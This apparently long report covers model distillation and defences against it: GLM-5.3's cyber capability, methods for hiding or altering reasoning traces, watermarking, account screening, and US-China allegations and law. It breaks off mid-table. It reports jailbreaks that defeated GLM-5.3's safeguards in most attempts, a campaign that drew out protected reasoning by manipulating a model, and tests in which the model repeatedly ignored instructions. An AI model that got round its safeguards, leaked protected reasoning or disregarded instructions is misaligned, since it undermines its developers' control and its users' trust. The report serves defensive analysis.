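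The best independent evidence on what these models can do comes from government testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards institute. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, four to seven months behind the best closed models.

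CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. The security research firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

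Distillation may have contributed to this ability, but Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The closest American comparison is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered it only to selected defenders, so a rival would have had trouble collecting its outputs, though it may have been possible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class and that all the other misuse involved less capable models.

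Zhipu held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so someone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

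GLM-5.3's safety training doesn't seem to have been very effective. Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has called for action against Chinese distillation, so an independent test would carry more weight. Because the researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude rather than with its own earlier stages, the results can't show whether distillation weakened the model's refusals, failed to supply them or had nothing to do with them.

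Stronger refusals might not have lasted long anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model like this for a few thousand dollars of computation, because its weights are public. That would be true even if Zhipu had never used another company's output. Fasano and colleagues judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their own systems.

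## What a model's owner can do to prevent copying

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, it can no longer control who uses the model to train others. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still decide what its API returns and who may use it. But a response that helps a customer is usually also useful for training a student model, so the owner can only make copying slower and more expensive. It can withhold part of the output, alter the output so that students learn less from it, mark it to help detect copying later, or screen accounts and requests. The large companies combine several of these methods. For example, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

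### Withholding the reasoning

Companies have put most of their effort into protecting reasoning traces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls them "a prime target" in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). OpenAI tested how much the exact wording of a trace matters by training student models on programming and defensive security tasks. After supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the students that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

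In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small student model gains from commercial models' written reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
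| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

On the school problems in GSM8K, almost all of the student's improvement came from the reasoning. On MATH, reasoning added only 1 to 5 points beyond what the student gained from answers alone, perhaps because the problems were too hard for such a small model. The value of withholding reasoning therefore depends on the task and the student.

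Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning offers partial protection. Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still improved. Withholding reasoning also can't protect an ability that a student can learn from another model. In the same study, reasoning traces from an open-weight teacher with 7 billion parameters brought the student to about 57% on GSM8K, slightly higher than traces from any of the commercial models did.

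Hiding a model's reasoning takes more than leaving it out of the response, because the model often needs that reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic handles this by returning the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with each new message. Outsiders can't read the encrypted blocks, but Claude has to be able to use them, so a company must also prevent its model from repeating what it has read. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign in which the operators obtained protected reasoning by manipulating the model's interactions, without breaking the encryption.

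Both companies have responded by tying each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O'Shei. OpenAI also scans what its models send to outside tools for leaked reasoning. Anthropic's API, for the accounts and models its rule covers, returns an error if the customer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before a thinking block. Customers can choose to drop the affected blocks instead, but Claude then continues without that reasoning.

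Anthropic also limits which accounts can use a block of reasoning. According to its *Release notes*, blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. According to *Preserved thinking*, the API for several recent models can leave out a block produced by another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds, but the model answers without that reasoning.

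These rules create work for honest developers. If a company's programming assistant changes its list of tools halfway through a job, and the rule applies to the company's account, the developer has to handle the error, redesign the assistant to keep the list fixed, or accept that Claude will lose some of its earlier reasoning. A company that moves a conversation between two unlinked accounts has a similar problem.

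Anthropic also charges customers for reasoning they can't read, at the same rate as the response. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 5,000 hidden tokens cost 20 cents. O'Shei objects that customers need this text to supervise agents because, though not fully reliable, it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues add in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure important steps.

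In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Collecting 1,000 reasoning traces would take about 1,850 attempts at the first rate and 500,000 at the second, which would cost more and be much easier to notice. But OpenAI chose the attacks used in the tests, and the success rate could be higher for attacks it hasn't thought of.

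### Altering the text

An owner can also use antidistillation, which means showing the reasoning in a form that people can follow but student models learn less from. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The owner doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, in place of the copier's student. As the teacher writes, software estimates how much each possible next token would help the proxy learn a task, and makes the teacher less likely to choose the most helpful ones.

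Tests of such defences had assumed that a student would train equally on everything it received. A real developer can decide which outputs deserve more attention, so Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a contest between teacher and student. Let q be the probability distribution of the teacher's original outputs, r that of the altered outputs it releases, and w the mixture on which the student chooses to train. If v(y) is how useful an output y is for training, the two sides play for

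min over r, max over w, of the average of v(y) when y comes from w,

with two limits:

KL(r‖q) ≤ ε and KL(w‖r) ≤ ρ.

The first limit reflects the owner's need to keep its product useful, and a larger ε lets the owner alter the outputs more. The second limit sets how selective the student can be. If ρ is zero, the student must train on all the released outputs equally, and a larger ρ lets it concentrate on the most useful ones. Whatever the value of ρ, the student can train only on outputs the teacher released.

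For a given measure of usefulness, the owner's best reply is to release each output with a probability proportional to

q(y) · e^(−λv(y)),

where λ sets the strength of the defence. The more useful an output is to a student, the more this rule reduces its probability. ADS approximates the rule by defining v as the improvement that a small training step on the output would bring to the proxy. That is slow to estimate for every token.

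Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the difference between the logarithms of the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities:

v(y) = ln q(y) − ln s(y),

where s is the proxy's distribution. An output that the teacher finds likely and the proxy finds unlikely probably contains something the proxy hasn't learned. Putting this v into the rule turns the exponential into (s/q)^λ, so the released probability is proportional to

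q(y)^(1−λ) · s(y)^λ.

They call the method Product-of-Experts (PoE) because it multiplies two models' probabilities. The software applies the formula one token at a time, but the invented example below applies it to the next step of a solution, with λ set to 0.65, the value the researchers used for school problems.

| Next step | Teacher | Proxy | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clever shortcut | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
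| A routine calculation | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A mistake | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The shortcut, which would have taught the student most, becomes much rarer. Most of its probability goes to the routine calculation, which leads to the same answer. But the proxy makes more mistakes than the teacher, so the chance of a mistake rises from 1% to 5%, and an honest user gets a slightly worse model.

### What a selective student recovers

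The researchers compared ADS and PoE using a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, so the defences had to work against a model they weren't designed for. The researchers trained one version of the student on all traces equally and another with more weight on the traces that seemed most useful. Scores are percentages, and generation time is relative to the undefended teacher.

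| Problems | Defence | Teacher's score | Student training equally | Selective student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

ADS lowered the GSM8K score of a student that trained on everything equally by 23 points, but it lowered the selective student's score by only 5, about as much as the teacher's own score fell. Honest users would therefore lose about as much accuracy as the copier, and the owner would need nearly three times as long to generate each response. PoE took much less time. It also lowered the selective student's score by two points more than ADS did, but that difference is within the variation between training runs.

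The MATH results are less informative about either defence, because the student reached only 15% even without one. Allouah and colleagues regard the selective student's scores as a lower bound on what copying could achieve, since that student only reweighted traces it already had. Their evidence comes from small models solving mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how well these methods would protect a leading model's programming or agent skills.

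ADS is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half the size and kept the same strength, the teacher's GSM8K score fell to 21%. With PoE, the teacher still scored 78% after the same change. When the researchers weakened ADS to suit the new proxy, the teacher's score recovered to 82%, but the selective student again reached 52%.

PoE also leaves the reasoning more readable than ADS does. On a word problem about aeroplane seats, PoE produced a clear four-step solution, while ADS produced a garbled copy of the question that repeated the word "raid" several times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how easily a person could check each trace, and it gave PoE more high ratings than ADS on both sets of problems. A person who rated 30 of the traces mostly agreed with Claude.

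A student's low score can also hide how much reasoning a defence has removed from the text. Ma and colleagues proposed rewriting traces after the teacher has finished, and reported that this cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the training data that Ma's group had released and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. A student trained on such traces has little more than final answers to learn from, so a low score is to be expected, and a user has almost no reasoning left to check.

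### Making the alterations harder to notice

Garbled text annoys users and helps a copier spot which traces to distrust. Hartman and colleagues argue that a defence should therefore be hard to detect. They criticise ADS for its repeated and meaningless words. They also criticise DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to make its text harder to learn from. A DOGe trace can look normal at a glance but contain phrases such as "savings account vertical straight line" in the middle of a calculation.

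Their own method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), deletes only a few sentences from a trace. It relies on research by Bogdan and colleagues, who found that a small number of sentences, called thought anchors, have an unusually strong influence on the rest of a model's reasoning. Many of these set out a plan or express doubt, as in "Wait, I made a mistake". Calculations that carry out the plan tend to have less influence.

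TARS finds the anchors using the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Some parts of this mechanism, called attention heads, consistently focus on the same few sentences. TARS scores each sentence by how much attention these heads give it from several sentences later. It then deletes up to a chosen number of sentences, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. TARS works on finished traces, so the teacher's final answers don't change, and it needs neither a proxy nor the slow calculations that ADS makes during generation.

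The researchers first checked whether a student pays attention to the same sentences as its teacher. The correlation between the two models' rankings of sentences in mathematics traces rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 afterwards. The models also shared more of their five highest-ranked sentences. This fits the idea that the student inherits the teacher's anchors, but most of the agreement existed before distillation.

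Hartman and colleagues report that TARS consistently made students worse across two teachers, three sets of problems and four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. This is somewhat surprising, since Li, Yue and colleagues found that students of this size did better with short solutions than with long traces full of doubts and checks. The difference may be that those short solutions were complete, whereas a trace with missing sentences may jump from one idea to another without explanation.

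TARS deletes sentences it treats as redundant, so a reader can still follow the calculation. But a reader deciding whether to trust the answer may care most about the passages expressing doubt about it. Without them, the trace can look more certain than the original reasoning was.

Hartman and colleagues also mention a defence by Diao and colleagues against networks of accounts. Two people who ask a model the same question normally get independent samples of its possible answers, so a network can collect many different solutions. Diao's method correlates the random choices behind similar requests from different accounts, while a single user notices no difference. The network should then get less variety for the same money, though each answer remains as useful for training as before.

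### Marking outputs for later detection

A mark in the text a model generates doesn't stop anyone from training on it, but it may later help the model's owner show that someone did. Allouah and colleagues cite two examples, a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and the antidistillation fingerprinting of Xu and colleagues (2026).

In Kirchenbauer's method, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two lists at every position, depending on the preceding text. The model slightly favours words from one of them, the "green" list. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. If the lists are equally long, unmarked text should contain about half green words. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the test is

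z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2).

Unmarked text has about a one in 30,000 chance of reaching z = 4. If 60% of the tokens in marked text are green, 400 tokens are enough to reach this level, since (240 − 200) / 10 = 4.

A student that trains on the text may pick up some of the same preference. Suppose 51% of the student's own words are green. The owner would then need about 40,000 tokens from the student to reach a z of 4, which would cost two cents at $0.50 per million. (These percentages are invented, and a student might inherit no measurable preference at all.)

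Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the student's developer had broken any rules. People post AI-generated text on the web, and a developer can collect it without using the teacher's API, as LMSYS did with the ShareGPT conversations. A mark can show that the text reached the student, but the owner needs account records to show how it got there.

Marks also work least well where the model has little choice of words. After "12 × 8 =", a model that favours green words must still write 96 to answer correctly. Code and mathematics contain many such positions, so they have less room for a mark than an essay does. They are also among the abilities that copiers most want. In ordinary prose, a mark makes the choice of words slightly less natural for users.

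### Screening accounts and requests

An owner can also identify users who are distilling its model and refuse to serve them. In February 2026, Anthropic described classifiers for spotting signs of distillation in API requests, including attempts to draw out step-by-step reasoning, and other tools for finding groups of accounts that act together. The company was also sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

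A single request rarely reveals that someone is distilling a model. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning, which plenty of honest customers might also ask. Such a request looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Checking accounts individually doesn't help much either, since those in the campaigns Anthropic described averaged only about 700 exchanges each.

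Closing accounts has a limited effect because the operators replace them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of these customers may have lost their service when Anthropic closed an account. Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had often used them to get access. Honest students, researchers and founders now have to prove more about themselves for the same access.

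In October 2026, Anthropic reported "early evidence" that its newer methods had reduced the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the strongest evidence that defences work outside the laboratory, although it comes from the company itself. The figure leaves out any campaign Anthropic has not detected. It also covers only reasoning, and distillers may still collect ordinary answers.

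The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Customers may have to pay for a blocked request even though they get no response. Even this low rate can disrupt agents, which may make hundreds of requests in one job. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, a job with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

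The rate also doesn't show what share of blocked requests come from honest users, because that share depends on how common distillation is. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and its classifier catches 90% of the requests from distillers.

| Requests from distillers | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocked requests that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1 in 100) | 90,000 | 9,900 | 10% |
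| 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 900 | 10,000 | 92% |

In the second case, a company that closed accounts after a single flagged request would mostly punish innocent customers. It could reduce the harm by waiting for several warnings from the same account or group of accounts, but distillers would collect more data in the meantime.

The effect of a 90 to 99% reduction on a distiller depends on what the distiller wants to build. DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 records. A developer seeking that many from Claude would get between 8,000 and 80,000. Even the lower figure is eight times the number of traces used to train s1, so the developer could still build a narrow reasoning model, but a general assistant would be much harder to make.

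The distiller could instead collect data for longer. At a tenth of the old rate, collecting a month's worth would take ten months, and at a hundredth, more than eight years. In the earlier example, the owner of a teacher model with no equal recovered its pretraining cost in just over six months. A defence that only delays copying could therefore protect most of the owner's income, provided that the distiller has no other way to get the data.

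## Copying across borders and the law

A company can close a distiller's accounts, but it can do little to stop a developer in another country from opening new ones. American AI companies have therefore asked their government for help, and most of their complaints concern China. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude there, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's output in bulk has to get it through somebody else.

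### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with the Alibaba figure in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank.

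| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning, long tasks |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts, which comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day.

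Anthropic says it linked each of the February campaigns with high confidence to a developer, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

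Anthropic made these counts from records that outsiders can't inspect. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these developers and supports export controls against China. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a developer gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are by far the fewest, but that is 150 times the number of examples used to train s1 and about a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its own R1 students.

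Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI had written to Congress earlier that February about DeepSeek, which it accused of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the companies in a joint advisory. They said that the four developers in the table, along with StepFun and Zhipu, had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The developers allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams, used software that switched to another route when an American company blocked one, and bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that pass on requests while hiding where they come from. SCSP points out that a transfer station may have many customers who aren't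 distilling anything.

DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, it said, but DeepSeek hadn't deliberately added such text. This response doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about Claude. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of GPUs.

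In July 2026 China's commerce ministry defended the companies as a group, calling the accusations unfounded and an example of "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones and that some already led the world in certain fields.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

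The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party conclude in their November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. The three security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese developers' work. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

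Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for the article, which AsiaOne carried. They show that distillation in China has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training a Qwen model. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it doesn't tell companies in its documents to distil American models.

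This is good evidence that the practice is common, and some researchers have openly named their teacher models in published papers. It doesn't show how much the practice has contributed to the leading Chinese models.

The timing doesn't show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. SCSP's report tracks the gap between the best models from each country on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or around the start of the distillation campaigns that the agencies describe, which they date from "at least late 2024". The gap then widened while several of those campaigns were under way. Earlier distillation could have contributed to the narrowing, and the gap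 might have widened further without the later campaigns, but the index can't separate these effects. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering advances.

The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the output of American models including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three was released. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later, in which case most of the models on the list can't explain the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available in time, but neither is a reasoning model. DeepSeek says R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

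Some of the other entries don't describe unauthorised distillation. Moonshot allegedly distilled gpt-oss-20b, among other models, but OpenAI released that model with open weights under a licence that lets anyone distil it. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's access rules, but using a model to write software isn't the same as training another model on its output.

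The allegations about newer models are more specific. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scores 158 on the Epoch index and Fable 5 scores 163. Distillation could explain much of Kimi K3's performance, but Moonshot could also have achieved most of it by other means. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours strong action against distillers but accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular developer. Measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the extracted text, which only the developers could do. Output from American models has probably sped up Chinese work on reasoning and programming, the abilities that distillers targeted most, but it has not been shown to be the main reason for China's progress.

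### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

A company's terms of use are its most direct legal protection. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A customer who breaks these terms can lose their account and be sued for breach of contract.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. LMSYS, for example, got Vicuna's training text from ShareGPT, not from OpenAI. A developer that buys output from a reseller, known as a transfer station, may also not be bound by the terms, though a court could hold it responsible for encouraging the reseller to break them. Even when suing a direct customer, an American company would have to prove who was behind a false account and then collect damages from a business that may have no assets in the United States.

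Copyright does little to help a company stop others from training models on its model's output. In the United States it protects only works with a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no protection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have also given customers whatever rights the companies might have had in the output. Copyright covers the wording of a text but not the skill behind it, so a student model that learns to solve equations from Claude's solutions hasn't necessarily copied anything the law protects.

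Trade secret law fits some cases better. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer that a company sells to any paying customer is hard to describe as a secret, but the hidden reasoning behind it is a better candidate, since companies now encrypt it. The statute also requires that the information was obtained, disclosed or used through improper means. These include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering, which means working out how a product works by studying it. A developer that opened accounts under false names to extract hidden reasoning would therefore be in a weaker position than one that collected ordinary answers under its own name.

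Whether this copying counts as theft is also a diplomatic issue. Reuters reports that US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, the regulators said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

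### The White House memorandum

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, set out the US government's position in NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. He accepted that the resulting models don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also recognised in the memorandum that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

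The memorandum commits the government to tell American companies what it knows about distillers and their methods, work with them on best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The September advisory does the first two. For instance, it recommends that companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, a form of antidistillation.

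The third commitment is much vaguer. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises the White House for not specifying the legal powers it would use or a plan for enforcement. It adds that NSTM-4 leaves out the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. The State Department acted quickly, reportedly telling its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the executive branch still hadn't issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

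American companies also hesitate to help each other. A list of fraudulent accounts at one company would be useful to the others, since distillers spread their requests across several companies. But competitors that exchange information and then refuse the same customers may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. Just Security reports that this uncertainty has limited cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum. Its author thinks courts would probably accept narrow exchanges of security information, and works for an organisation that has asked the government to say so formally. In 2014 the antitrust agencies issued a statement giving companies similar reassurance about sharing information on cyberattacks.

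### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), a bill in Congress, would make some of these intentions legal duties. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later.

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign entities that had conducted "model extraction attacks" or supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts. The department would publish their names in an "Attackers List" and update its assessment every year for three years. A committee of government officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

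The president wouldn't have to use that last power, which Just Security considers a strength because the government could withhold sanctions in return for a promise to stop copying. But a developer that didn't expect to be sanctioned would have little reason to make such a promise, and Just Security acknowledges that earlier American responses to Chinese copying were disappointing.

IAPS supports the bill but wants several changes. The current draft doesn't address the antitrust problem or stop federal agencies from using models built by the entities it lists. It also doesn't establish that extraction is theft of trade secrets. If it did, the government could use further sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property. Because models change quickly, IAPS suggests requiring assessments at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three.

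Critics worry more about how the bill defines an attack. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that the definition depends too heavily on whether someone broke a company's terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect alter the scope of a federal sanctions law by rewriting its own terms. The article also reports concerns that the government could list a company based on a competitor's claims. The remedies it sets out are to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation.

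H.R. 8283 had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Just Security had suggested in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Also in October, members of both parties introduced a less ambitious bill that would have NIST write federal guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

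### Sanctions lists and chip controls

The US government doesn't need a new law to put a distiller on the Entity List. According to Zhou, it had not listed anyone for distillation as of October 2026. A listing would do little to stop a developer from opening false accounts with companies that already refuse to serve it. It would mainly affect the cloud providers and API resellers in between, which would have to check their customers more carefully or risk penalties.

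Zhipu was already on the Entity List when the agencies accused it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus models in 2026, and the listing did not prevent it from releasing GLM-5.3.

Export controls on advanced chips are a broader restriction, and people disagree about how distillation affects them. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* argues that distillation gets around the controls, because a developer can obtain abilities that it lacks the chips to create. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well as original development.

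Both arguments appear to be partly right. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 8,000 tokens, as in the earlier cost example, the total would be about 230 billion tokens. Generating them would use the American company's chips and none of Alibaba's. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on them once would take about 380,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of the 25 million needed to pretrain that model in the example. A student model with 8 billion parameters learning from 100,000 traces would need only 80 GPU-hours. Chip controls therefore barely restrict the copying step. They have more effect on the other work, which includes pretraining a strong base model, running large amounts of reinforcement learning and serving the finished model to customers.

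Export controls also have to cover chips that never enter China. Until recently, Chinese developers could rent time on American chips in other countries' data centres, a gap that IAPS had pointed out in the spring. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block this remote access. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This supports Anthropic's view that distillation can't replace chips, at least for a company that wants to keep up with the strongest models. Enforcement is a separate problem, as IAPS notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4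 model inside China on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

### Rules based on training computation

Under some laws, the number of operations used to train a model helps determine whether it needs extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report major incidents and protect the model against theft. Computation is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, and it is a reasonable guide to the abilities of models trained from scratch.

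Distillation weakens that connection. The table applies the rule of thumb for counting operations to the earlier example, where an 8-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters.

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
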